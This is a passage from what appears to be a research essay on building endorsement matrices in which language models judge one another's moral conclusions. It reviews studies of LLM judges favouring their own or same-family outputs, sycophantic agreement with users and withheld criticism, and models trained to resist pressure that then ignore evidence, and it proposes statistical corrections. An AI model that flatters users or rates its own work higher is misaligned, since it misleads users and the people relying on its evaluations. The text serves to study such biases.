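Chae and colleagues' second experiment directly tested how a judge's belief about authorship affects its ratings. For each judge, they paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally. They then showed it one selection at a time, described either as its own or as another language model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own received an average rating of 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Selections labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 when the judge had actually made them and 4.48 when it had not. The "own" label therefore raised ratings by about 0.4 points, while actual authorship had almost no effect.

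Six of the ten judges rated selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own, and lower when they were labelled as another model's, than when they had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings of selections labelled as its own, by 0.275 points, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings of those labelled as another model's, by 0.340. In an endorsement matrix, Claude's bias would inflate its endorsement of itself, on the diagonal, and GPT-5.5's would inflate its distance from other models. If the two judged each other's conclusions with labels attached, the measured distance from GPT-5.5 to Claude would probably be larger than the distance from Claude to GPT-5.5, even if their values were identical.

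The effect isn't limited to story ingredients, but it depends on what the judge is asked to rate. In a repetition with research proposals, which a third model had rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings.

A model's belief about its own identity can bias it as much as a label on the text can. Lehr and colleagues asked models to pair positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o showed no preference when nobody had told it which model it was. After one line telling it that it was ChatGPT, it favoured ChatGPT over Gemini 94% of the time. When told that it was Gemini instead, it favoured ChatGPT 0.2% of the time. Pairing words is very different from moral reflection, but Lehr and colleagues also found the bias when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. An instruction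 such as "You are Ben" might likewise make a model favour whatever it takes to be Ben's view, which is another reason to ask "Would Ben accept this?" instead.

Ansari and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because their labels gave the models' names, while Chae and colleagues' labels showed whether the work was the judge's own. A name has the same effect only if the judge recognises it as its own, and Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both readily agreed that they were a version of Claude.

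### Models from the same family

If familiarity causes part of the bias, judges should also favour closely related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Judges from each family compared answers from all four, but no model judged its own answers. Each score in the table is the average support a family's answers received, where 1 would mean they won every comparison.

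| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Same-family preference | Own judge's support for its family minus its support for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The last column, calculated from the first, compares the scores within each judge's row. Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair in this column, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Comparing different judges' support for the same family removes that effect, and Qwen and Yi then show exactly the same preference for their own families. In an endorsement matrix, the equivalent is to compare scores within an author's column rather than an endorser's row.

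Awuni and colleagues also measured familiarity, and found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word, as text from other families. Allowing for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because a predictable answer may also have qualities that justify preferring it.

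In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found family preference in a format closer to endorsement. Their judges gave a yes or no on one criterion at a time, such as whether an answer contained no commas. Among answers that failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed those from other models in its family with how often it wrongly passed those from unrelated models. They left out the judge's own answers to isolate the family effect. Judges tended to favour models in their own family even though a program could check every criterion. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

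Family preference in judging moral conclusions would make related models look closer in their values than they are. Some of the apparent closeness could be real, since related models often have similar training and may have learned similar values.

### Testing for bias without an answer key

Many of these methods require a standard for which answer is correct, or at least better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates self-preference as the difference between how often a judge prefers its own answers and how often a panel of three other models prefers them. Pombal and colleagues use a majority vote of five models for medical criteria that no program can check.

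A panel's verdict on a moral conclusion reflects the panel's values, so it can't serve as an answer key. If a researcher compared Anna's verdicts with those of a panel of meat-eaters, her accepting "killing this lamb is wrong" would always look like favouritism towards her own view. Yang and colleagues' method needs no correct answers, but it has the same weakness because two other models decide which answers are equally good.

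Other methods don't require deciding who is right. The simplest is to hide the author's name, but this removes only the effect of labels. Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers even without seeing names.

To measure how much a judge favours a conclusion because it is labelled as its own, a researcher can show it the same conclusion and reasons in separate conversations, once as its own view and once as another model's. Because the text is identical, a consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the label. The researcher can also attribute the conclusion to the user to test whether the judge is merely agreeing with the person it is talking to.

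Having a third model paraphrase the answers removes much of their style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing answers in the same style, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The paraphrasing model should be neither the judge nor a model closely related to it. Somebody also has to check that the paraphrase preserves the claim. If it softened "killing animals for food is always wrong" to "killing animals for food is hard to justify", Ben might accept the paraphrase after rejecting the original.

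The most direct test uses conclusions that two models share. Suppose models A and B agree on 200 conclusions, and each has written its own version of them, with reasons. A researcher asks A to judge both versions and a neutral version by a third model. A accepts 194 conclusions in its own version, 190 in the neutral version and 171 in B's. The conclusions are the same in all three, so A's disagreement with B about values can't explain the differences. B's reasons might be worse, though, so the researcher should also repeat the test with the same reasons in every version.

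If B's reasons are not the cause, the way B presents its conclusions makes A reject a tenth of those it would otherwise accept. The researcher could correct for this by dividing A's score for all of B's conclusions by 0.9. A score of 0.63 would become 0.7, and the distance would shrink from 0.37 to 0.3. This assumes that A's bias is equally strong on the conclusions that A and B dispute, which the test can't check because it uses only conclusions they agree on.

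## Judges that agree with whatever they are shown

A judge may favour every author's conclusions, not only its own. If a language model says yes to "killing this lamb is wrong" in one conversation and yes to "killing this lamb is not wrong" in another, at least one of the answers isn't based on its judgment about the lamb. This is sycophantic acceptance, in which the judge accepts a conclusion because somebody has put it forward, not because of its merits as the judge sees them. Survey researchers call the same tendency in people acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size in human surveys.

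### Smaller distances and false asymmetry

Suppose a judge agrees automatically with a share s of all conclusions and gives its real verdict on the rest. If its real score for an author is E, the researcher will measure

s + (1 − s)E

The measured distance is then 1 − s times the real one, so a judge with s = 0.4 turns a distance of 0.5 into 0.3. Every distance in that judge's row of the endorsement matrix shrinks by the same factor, so the judge still appears closest to the right author.

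Comparisons between rows are less reliable. Suppose models A and B would each reject half of the other's conclusions on reflection, but A agrees automatically 40% of the time and B only 10%. The measured distances would then be 0.30 from A to B and 0.45 from B to A. A would look more open to B's values than B is to A's, although the real distances are both 0.50.

A sycophantic judge can also make the measured distances violate the triangle inequality when the real distances satisfy it. Suppose the real distances are 0.3 from A to B, 0.3 from B to C and 0.5 from A to C. If only B is sycophantic, with s = 0.5, the measured distance from B to C falls to 0.15. The path from A to C through B then totals 0.45, which is less than the direct distance of 0.5.

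Judges differ widely in how readily they change a verdict when challenged. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, asked 13 models whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong, then disputed each answer without offering new evidence. On one set of images, GPT-4o reversed 2.5% of its verdicts and InternVL3.5-38B reversed 65.6%.

### Nearby and distant views

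The formula assumes that a judge agrees with every conclusion equally readily. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas and found that most agree with some conclusions more readily than others. One dilemma asks whether a hospital short of beds should first admit a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent). Wang and Koch read the probability of each answer from the models' output, except for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose probabilities aren't available, so they asked it each question 20 times.

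In their first study, they reminded a model of its most likely answer and showed it a one- or two-sentence argument for a position on the other side of the scale. The table shows how far the model's average answer moved toward that position, as a share of the gap between the two positions.

| Model | Gap of 1 or 2 points | Gap of 4 to 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% |
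| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% |

Five models closed a significantly smaller share of the wide gaps than of the narrow ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did the opposite. In 157 trials at a distance of 4 points or more, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never moved to the position the argument supported. The probability of that answer rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points at a distance of 4, and not at all at 5 or 6. However, at a distance of 4, its original answer became 34.5 percentage points less likely on average, and most of that probability went to positions in between.

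A judge like this agrees too readily with authors who are already close to it, so its distances to them shrink more than its distances to other authors. The matrix would then exaggerate how neatly value systems fall into groups. The pattern resembles the parents who accept only views within 2 points of their own, a range psychologists call a latitude of acceptance. Wang and Koch estimated the point at which each model starts responding differently to distance. They could locate it reliably in five models, from 2.3 points for Phi-4 to 4.5 for GPT-5.4. They think newer models have a wider range, but the evidence is thin because only two of the five models are newer and the margins of error overlap (3.2 to 4.9 for GPT-5.4 and 2.2 to 4.4 for GPT-4o).

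Some of this movement may not be sycophancy. Each trial included an argument, and reflection is supposed to let good arguments change one's mind. Arguments for distant positions might also be worse. To check this, Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit without showing it the distances. Adjusting for these ratings, and for length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by no more than 19%. They also wrote new arguments for 20 dilemmas five times and tested four models. The effect had the same direction in 19 of 20 runs.

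Rewording the dilemmas was more disruptive. Five models each judged about 16 dilemmas in three wordings, and their favourite answer stayed the same in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas. A model's "own view" on this scale therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes the case. On 17 factual questions, distance made no significant difference for three of the four models tested. The effect may therefore be specific to moral questions, though 17 is a small number compared with 78.

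### Whose view it is supposed to be

The second study gave the model no argument. Wang and Koch chose a position the model had not preferred and added a line such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." In other trials, the line attributed the same answer to the user or to another AI assistant. They counted the model as adopting the position if it became more likely than the model's original choice.

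| Model | "Your" answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

The line gave no reasons, so these models can't have been persuaded by any. No model adopted the user's supposed answer more often than its own supposed answer, so the tendency to be consistent seems at least as strong as the tendency to please. Similarly, "own" labels raised ratings of story ingredients. Most of the effect on the models' answers comes from the word "your". On 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the position 81% of the time with the full line and 11% when the line mentioned only "an earlier response".

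The differences between sources are much smaller in the newer models, but those models' answers depended heavily on how the line was worded. When it was "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully", GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position in 85% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 54%. When it said only that some people found the position reasonable, the rates were 7% and 6%. The models may have misread the instruction to evaluate the position as a request to argue for it. Even so, the same effect could distort measurements of endorsement, because every endorsement prompt asks the judge to consider a conclusion carefully.

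When a model had adopted a planted position, Wang and Koch then gave it an argument for its original answer. The models kept between 26% (GPT-4o) and 47% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the adopted positions, except Qwen-2.5, which kept 86%. A verdict can therefore withstand a counterargument without being an endorsement. These figures may overstate how firmly the models held the adopted positions, because the prompt repeated the planted line along with the counterargument.

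### One ally against a majority

The third study staged a discussion between four copies of the same model. One copy gave its answer, the other three argued for positions that Wang and Koch had assigned them, and the first copy then answered again. The table shows how often the first copy's original answer ended up with a probability below 50%. The study excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 because sampling its answers would have cost too much.

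| Model | Three supporters | Two supporters, one opponent | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 9% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 10% | 3% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 20% | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35% | 66% | 85% | 93% |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two less capable models, gave way more often with each additional opponent. The other five mostly held out against a majority as long as they had one ally, and gave way much more often when they had none. Solomon Asch and later psychologists found the same pattern in people. An endorsement prompt usually contains only the author's reasons, so the judge has no ally.

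Oddly, GPT-4o abandoned its answer more often with three supporters than with one. A likely explanation is that supporters could argue for a more extreme position on the same side of the scale. A model that moved from 5 to 7 would then be counted as abandoning its answer, even though it had become more convinced.

Wang and Koch acknowledge that the more capable models in their sample are mostly also the newer ones, so they can't separate the effects of capability and newness. Opponents with distant views also wrote less persuasive arguments, which weakens Wang and Koch's finding that models discount distant opponents. In all three studies, the model had to give its number before any explanation, so the results describe quick judgments better than reflective ones.

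### Nudges in both directions

A researcher who sees a judge agree with one nudge can't tell sycophancy from a real opinion. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, therefore nudge the judge both ways. They add a sentence to a question that favours one answer, such as "It is certainly the case", and in a separate trial add its negation. Neither sentence contains any evidence. Their score is

S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

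P₊ is how often the model gives an answer when nudged towards it, P₋ is how often it gives that answer when nudged away, and τ is a constant (0.000001) that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudges make no difference. A score of 0.3 means the model gives the answer twice as often when nudged towards it as when nudged away.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 questions from each of three collections. On moral quarrels from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3). On public debates, such as whether video games make children smarter, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.66 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.06. A negative score means the model tends to contradict the user. When the user sounded more certain, most other models agreed more, but Haiku's average fell to −0.35.

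The logarithm makes these scores hard to convert into a correction for distances. If a judge follows the nudge with probability s, then P₊ − P₋ equals s whatever the judge's real opinions are, but S depends on those opinions. With s = 0.3, S is 0.21 if the judge would otherwise give the answer 70% of the time, and 0.72 if it would otherwise give it 10% of the time. Extreme scores also depend on τ. Mistral reached 5.97 with one strong nudge, which means it chose the answer about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. With τ = 0.01, the same behaviour would score 1.97. The plain difference, P₊ − P₋, is more useful for endorsement.

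Bhalla and Gligorić also tried to reduce sycophancy. Telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 contradict the user more. Showing the models ten worked examples was more effective. The examples included questions such as what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced Opus's score on the debate questions from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain, but Haiku's remained negative, at −0.37.

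### Verdicts given to the person concerned

A judge can also be sycophantic when the user hasn't stated an opinion. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about the poster's own behaviour in a quarrel. They first asked the models to comment on "the narrator's" actions, then sent the same posts as messages from a user. In their replies to the user, the models left out between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the criticisms they had made of the narrator.

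These rates are large enough to distort a comparison between judges. Suppose each writer is claiming to have done nothing wrong. Judging independently, Claude rejected 94% of these claims and Llama 87.5%, so their distances from the writers were nearly equal. The shift rates imply that when the judges addressed the writers directly, Claude rejected 68% and Llama 47.5%. The gap between the two judges grew from 6.5 to 20.5 percentage points, although the posts were the same.

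The models rarely became more critical when addressing the user, but some had little opportunity to. Claude had independently cleared only 12 of the 200 writers, and it criticised none of those 12 when addressing the user.

A model may withhold criticism without accepting the claim. Li and colleagues also recorded whether replies to a separate set of 400 posts about unpopular opinions took any position. Models rarely or never went from disagreement to full agreement, but GPT-5 stopped taking a position on 17.6% of the opinions it had independently disagreed with. A researcher who counted those replies as agreement would overcount acceptances. The models also withheld more criticism when given information about the user's emotions. Telling them that the user had been feeling lonely increased the share of criticisms they withheld in the quarrels by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and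 telling them that the user had been joyful increased it by 7.8.

Newer models still have the problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, described 1,000 quarrels to each of four models (ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash), once from each party's side, in separate conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both parties that they were not at fault in 43% of quarrels on its public chat website and in 82.3% through its API. In most of the study's other comparisons, the models were more sycophantic on the public website. Researchers who report an endorsement score should therefore also report how they accessed the model.

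### Correcting the score with contrary conclusions

Putting both sides of a question to a judge also makes it possible to correct its score. For every conclusion on the author's list, the researcher writes a contrary, such as "killing this lamb is not wrong" for "killing this lamb is wrong", and puts the two to the judge in separate sessions. Suppose that the judge really accepts exactly one of each pair, and that a share s of its verdicts is automatic agreement. If p is the share of the author's conclusions that it really accepts, its acceptance rates are

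a = s + (1 − s)p for the conclusions

b = s + (1 − s)(1 − p) for the contraries

Adding them gives a + b = 1 + s, so

s = a + b − 1

p = (a − s) / (1 − s)

If the judge accepts 0.8 of the conclusions and 0.5 of the contraries, s is 0.3 and the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 0.71. The distance rises from 0.2 to 0.29. With 100 pairs, the verdicts would look like this:

| | Accepts the contrary | Rejects the contrary |
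|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the conclusion** | 30 | 50 |
| **Rejects the conclusion** | 20 | 0 |

The corrected score is 50/70, the share of the judge's rejections that fall on the contraries. A rejection can't be automatic agreement, so only rejections show which side the judge favors. A very sycophantic judge rarely rejects anything, which makes its score less precise. The standard error here is about 0.05, but if the judge accepted both sides of 85 pairs, the score would rest on 15 rejections and the standard error would be about 0.12.

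Testing one side alone can also make a real opinion look like sycophancy. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama 3 8B to respond as a friend in a casual conversation. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it had a stable preference. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides an average of 93% of the time. Two rates of 0.93 give s = 0.86 and a corrected score of 0.5, which means no preference.

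The correction fails if the judge can reasonably accept or reject both claims. "Killing animals for food is always wrong" and "killing animals for food is never wrong" may both be false, and an undecided judge will reject both. At the grade "permissible", a judge can sincerely accept both "we should cook without meat" and "we should cook with meat" as ways for a household to live. The correction would count this tolerance as sycophancy. Klem and Peters's quarrels have a similar weakness, since sometimes neither party is to blame. It is safer to estimate s from pairs of claims that can't both be acceptable, then assume s is the same for other pairs.

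The correction also assumes that automatic agreement is equally common for conclusions and contraries. Wang and Koch's first study suggests that it often isn't, because a judge may give in more readily to whichever claim is closer to its own view. Suppose a judge really accepts half of the conclusions. It also says yes to 60% of the conclusions it really rejects, because they are mild, but to only 20% of the contraries it really rejects. It then accepts 80% of all the conclusions and 60% of all the contraries, and the corrected score is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Badly written reasons for the contraries would have the same effect.

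Some judges lean towards no. Braun gave five models questions about legal texts. When GPT-4o had to choose between two neutral options in English, it chose the second 37% of the time, but when he asked whether it agreed with the first, it said no 58% of the time. With a judge like this, the two acceptance rates can add up to less than 1, which makes s negative. At the other extreme, a model's answers can reflect no judgment. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), models at an early stage of training gave nearly the same verdict whatever quarrel the post described. If that verdict is always yes, s is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

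The table of pairs helps detect such failures. If the assumptions hold, the judge never rejects both claims. Rates of 0.8 and 0.5 could also come from a judge that accepts both claims in 40 pairs and rejects both in 10, and the formula would still give s = 0.3. The researcher should publish all four counts and distrust the correction if the judge often rejects both claims.

### Judges that resist too much

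Training a judge to resist pressure can cause the opposite error. If a judge automatically rejects a share r of all conclusions, a real distance d appears as r + (1 − r)d. With r = 0.3, a distance of 0.2 becomes 0.44.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models to resist user pressure also makes them ignore good reasons. They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when a user merely objected, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading relevant evidence. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its answers under pressure, it gave way 32.9 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions. But it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when a reference note supplied the evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence avoided this loss on those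 questions, although similar trade-offs remained for some other models and subjects.

Buchan found a milder version of the problem when he altered Llama 3 8B's internal activity to make it disagree more. Its agreement fell by 89% on topics where it had agreed with both sides, but also by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Both studies used small models. Ma and colleagues asked only questions with a correct answer, while Buchan tested both facts and opinions but gave the model no arguments to weigh. So neither study shows how often current models reject good moral arguments.

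Room to reason may reduce the conflict. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, yielding to pressure and correcting its own mistakes behave like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. With enough room, the two separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. This is a good reason not to measure endorsement with one-word answers, the way Bhalla and Gligorić measured sycophancy.

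Low acceptance therefore doesn't prove that two value systems are far apart. If Ben rejects "buying this lamb is wrong" only because he is mistaken about the farmer, a model playing him should change its verdict once the mistake is corrected. If the verdict stays the same, the researcher has probably measured the model's tendency to repeat its earlier answer instead of Ben's distance from Anna.

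## A test design that separates values from judging habits

A safeguard against one bad judging habit may not prevent another. A judge may still approve of everyone when the authors' names are hidden, or prefer its own prose when the texts reach contrary conclusions. The safeguards work best combined in one procedure, followed by an analysis that separates general tendencies from the relation between two particular value systems.

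### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants an endorsement matrix for six language models, each judging by its own values. Before collecting any verdicts, she fixes the grade of acceptance and the amount of reflection. She also draws 100 conclusions from each model, with its reasons for them. She then takes these steps:

| Step | Error it exposes or removes |
|---|---|
| Have every model judge every model's conclusions, including its own | Mistaking general leniency for sympathy with one author |
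| Have a model from outside the group reword all conclusions and reasons | A preference for familiar style |
| Leave out the authors' names | Favouring one's own label or a famous name |
| Pair each conclusion with its contrary, in a separate conversation | Automatic agreement or refusal |
| Keep other judges' verdicts out of the prompt | Following the majority or defying it |
| Vary the wording of the question and the order of "yes" and "no" | Verdicts that depend on phrasing or position |
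| Ask for each verdict three times | Chance |

The outside model should reword the contraries too, so that they read like the conclusions. It should also be unrelated to the judges. Chae and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for their research proposals, and one of their judges was a related model, Claude Opus 4.7.

If judges see several items at once, a fixed order can bias the scores, even if it is the same for every judge. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models rate one another's answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The model in the first position scored 0.39 points higher when the order was fixed than when it was random. Because the same model always came first, its advantage would have looked like a merit of its answers. Shuffling the order spreads any such advantage across all the models.

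In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), some judges rated an identical answer higher after seeing what other models had contributed, while others rated it lower. In an endorsement matrix, these opposite shifts could create an asymmetry between two judges with the same values.

Related cases can still share a conversation, as long as it never contains both a conclusion and its contrary.

The procedure requires 21,600 verdicts, with six judges each assessing two versions of 600 conclusions three times. The different wordings and orders can be spread over the repetitions, so they require no extra verdicts. This number is manageable, since Margalit and colleagues collected 55,440 ratings in each of three conditions and the judging took a little over nine hours. Judges that reflect at length would need more time.

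If models play Anna, Ben and Carol instead of judging for themselves, every model should play each role equally often. If each role went to a different model, Ben's verdicts would reflect both his values and the habits of the model playing him, and a longer list of conclusions wouldn't separate the two. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows that more test items reduce random noise but don't change a judge's leniency, and proposes rotating the judges. With the same number of verdicts, a single judge disagreed with a panel of five about the best model in 51% of trials, and rotating all five reduced this to 20%. When models rotate through the roles, each model's average leniency raises all three rows by the same amount and cancels out of comparisons between them. Rotation wouldn't cancel a habit that appears in only one role, such as being lenient only when playing Ben.

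### Leniency, acceptability and the pair

Even careful verdicts leave a score with several possible explanations. If model A endorses 0.7 of B's conclusions, A may accept most things, nearly everyone may accept B's conclusions, or A may find B's particularly convincing. Psychologists have the same problem when one member of a team trusts another, an example that Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, uses to introduce a method of separating the explanations. According to Kenny (2021), he and Lawrence La Voie developed this method in the late 1970s, and they published it in 1984. It treats each judgment as a sum:

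E(i→j) = mean + leniency of i + acceptability of j + pair term for i and j

The mean is the average of all the scores value systems give one another. The leniency of value system i is how much more than average it endorses conclusions, whoever the author is. The acceptability of value system j is how much more than average others endorse its conclusions. Leniency and acceptability each sum to zero across the group. The pair term is what remains of a score after subtracting the mean, leniency and acceptability, and A's term for B can differ from B's term for A.

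All these parts can be substantial. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) reports that when people rate how much they like each other, the rater's leniency accounts for about 17% of the variation, the other person's popularity for 13%, and the particular pair for 38%. The remaining 32% is error.

Here is an invented matrix for three models:

| Endorser | A's conclusions | B's conclusions | C's conclusions | Row average |
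|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **B** | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| **Column average** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Endorsement is asymmetric in every pair. For example, A endorses 0.7 of C's conclusions, while C endorses 0.3 of A's. But each model gives the other two the same score, so differences in leniency explain all the asymmetries. Leniency is +0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, and subtracting it from each model's scores makes every score 0.5.

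The column averages seem to contradict this, since they make C's conclusions look the most acceptable. C scores well only because its judges were A and B, the two more lenient models. A's judges were B and C, the two stricter ones. The estimates have to allow for the fact that nobody's own verdicts count towards their column. With n value systems, a row average R, a column average K and an overall mean M, the formula is

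leniency = [(n−1)²R + (n−1)K] / [n(n−2)] − (n−1)M / (n−2)

For A this gives (4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4)/3 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. Swapping R and K gives the acceptability, which is 0 for all three models. The formula also reproduces the estimates in Kenny's six-person example in *Mathematics of the SRM*.

The same effect can create a false pattern in real data. Margalit and colleagues found that models whose answers scored higher tended to be stricter judges (a correlation of −0.69 across 12 models). Part of this may be arithmetic, because each model's strictness is calculated without its own answers, so the best model judges a slightly weaker set than the others.

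### The diagonal and the number of parties

The diagonal needs a separate term because endorsing one's own conclusions differs from endorsing someone else's. The researcher estimates leniency and acceptability from the other scores, uses them to predict each diagonal entry, and records how far the actual score exceeds or falls short of the prediction. Suppose A, B and C each endorse 0.9 of their own conclusions. The predictions are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. By this measure, C is the most attached to its own conclusions, although all three raw scores are the same. This attachment can be conviction or bias, and the researcher can't tell which from the model. Because no score can exceed 1, A's difference could be at most 0.3, while C's could reach 0.7.

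That limit affects the rest of the matrix too. If the mean is 0.5, a lenient endorser at +0.3 and a widely accepted author at +0.3 have a predicted score of 1.1, which is above the maximum of 1. When many scores are close to 0 or 1, a researcher should fit the same sum to the log-odds instead.

Three parties are enough for an illustration but not for a study. They provide six scores, and five are needed to estimate the mean, two leniencies and two acceptabilities, since the third of each follows from the other two. That leaves one number to describe all the pairs. If A and B had a special sympathy for each other, the analysis would make both look lenient and widely accepted, and C neither. Four parties provide twelve scores, of which seven are needed for the mean, leniencies and acceptabilities, leaving five for the pairs. Malloy (2022), in *ARRMA*, also gives four as the minimum.

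Small groups also exaggerate differences in leniency, because a judge who happens to be grouped with authors they find congenial looks lenient. In Kenny's example, the variance of the leniency estimates is 1.77 with six people and would be 2.11 if the same people were in groups of four. Correcting for group size gives 1.31 in both cases.

Pair terms contain random error as well as real sympathy, and one measurement can't separate the two. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, explain that the pair term is the residual when there is only one measure. The researcher can randomly divide each author's conclusions into two halves and calculate a matrix from each. Only pair terms that agree between the halves are evidence of a relation between two value systems. Repeating the same questions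 would be a weaker check, because any chance effects from the choice of conclusions would appear both times.

Once error is under control, the pair terms give a stricter test of mutual endorsement than two high scores do, because two lenient models will endorse each other, and everyone else, whatever their values. If A's term for B and B's term for A are both positive, each endorses more of the other's conclusions than their general tendencies predict. Psychologists call the correlation between such terms dyadic reciprocity. Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle report in *TripleR* that, for liking, it ranges from 0.26 among recent acquaintances to 0.61 among long-term ones. Their free software calculates all these quantities and can handle a few missing scores, which is useful when a model refuses to judge some author's conclusions.

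### Asymmetry that runs in a circle

A second invented matrix has the same row and column averages as the first, but its scores are different:

| Endorser | A's conclusions | B's conclusions | C's conclusions | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 |
| **Column average** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Leniency is again +0.2, 0 and −0.2, because it depends only on the averages. With leniency removed, A now endorses 0.6 of B's conclusions and B endorses 0.4 of A's. B endorses 0.6 of C's and C endorses 0.4 of B's, while C endorses 0.6 of A's and A endorses 0.4 of C's. Each model endorses more of the next model's conclusions in the circle than the next model endorses in return, so no ranking from most to least accepting can explain the pattern.

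Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, devised a way to measure how much of a set of comparisons is circular. The method, now known as HodgeRank, was meant for ranking things like films from incomplete ratings, but it works on any quantity that changes sign when the two sides swap places. The gap between two endorsement scores is such a quantity:

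g(i,j) = E(i→j) − E(j→i)

Jiang and colleagues compare the test for circularity to changing money. If exchange rates are consistent, someone who changes pounds into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into pounds ends up with the original sum. Likewise, if every gap is a difference between two positions on a single scale, the gaps around a loop add up to zero. In the first matrix they are 0.2 from A to B, 0.2 from B to C and −0.4 from C to A, which add up to zero. In the second they are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, which add up to 0.6.

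The next step is to find the scale that fits the gaps best, by least squares. When every pair has been measured equally well, each value system's position is the sum of its gaps with all the others, divided by the number of value systems. For the second matrix:

- A: (0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2
- B: (−0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0
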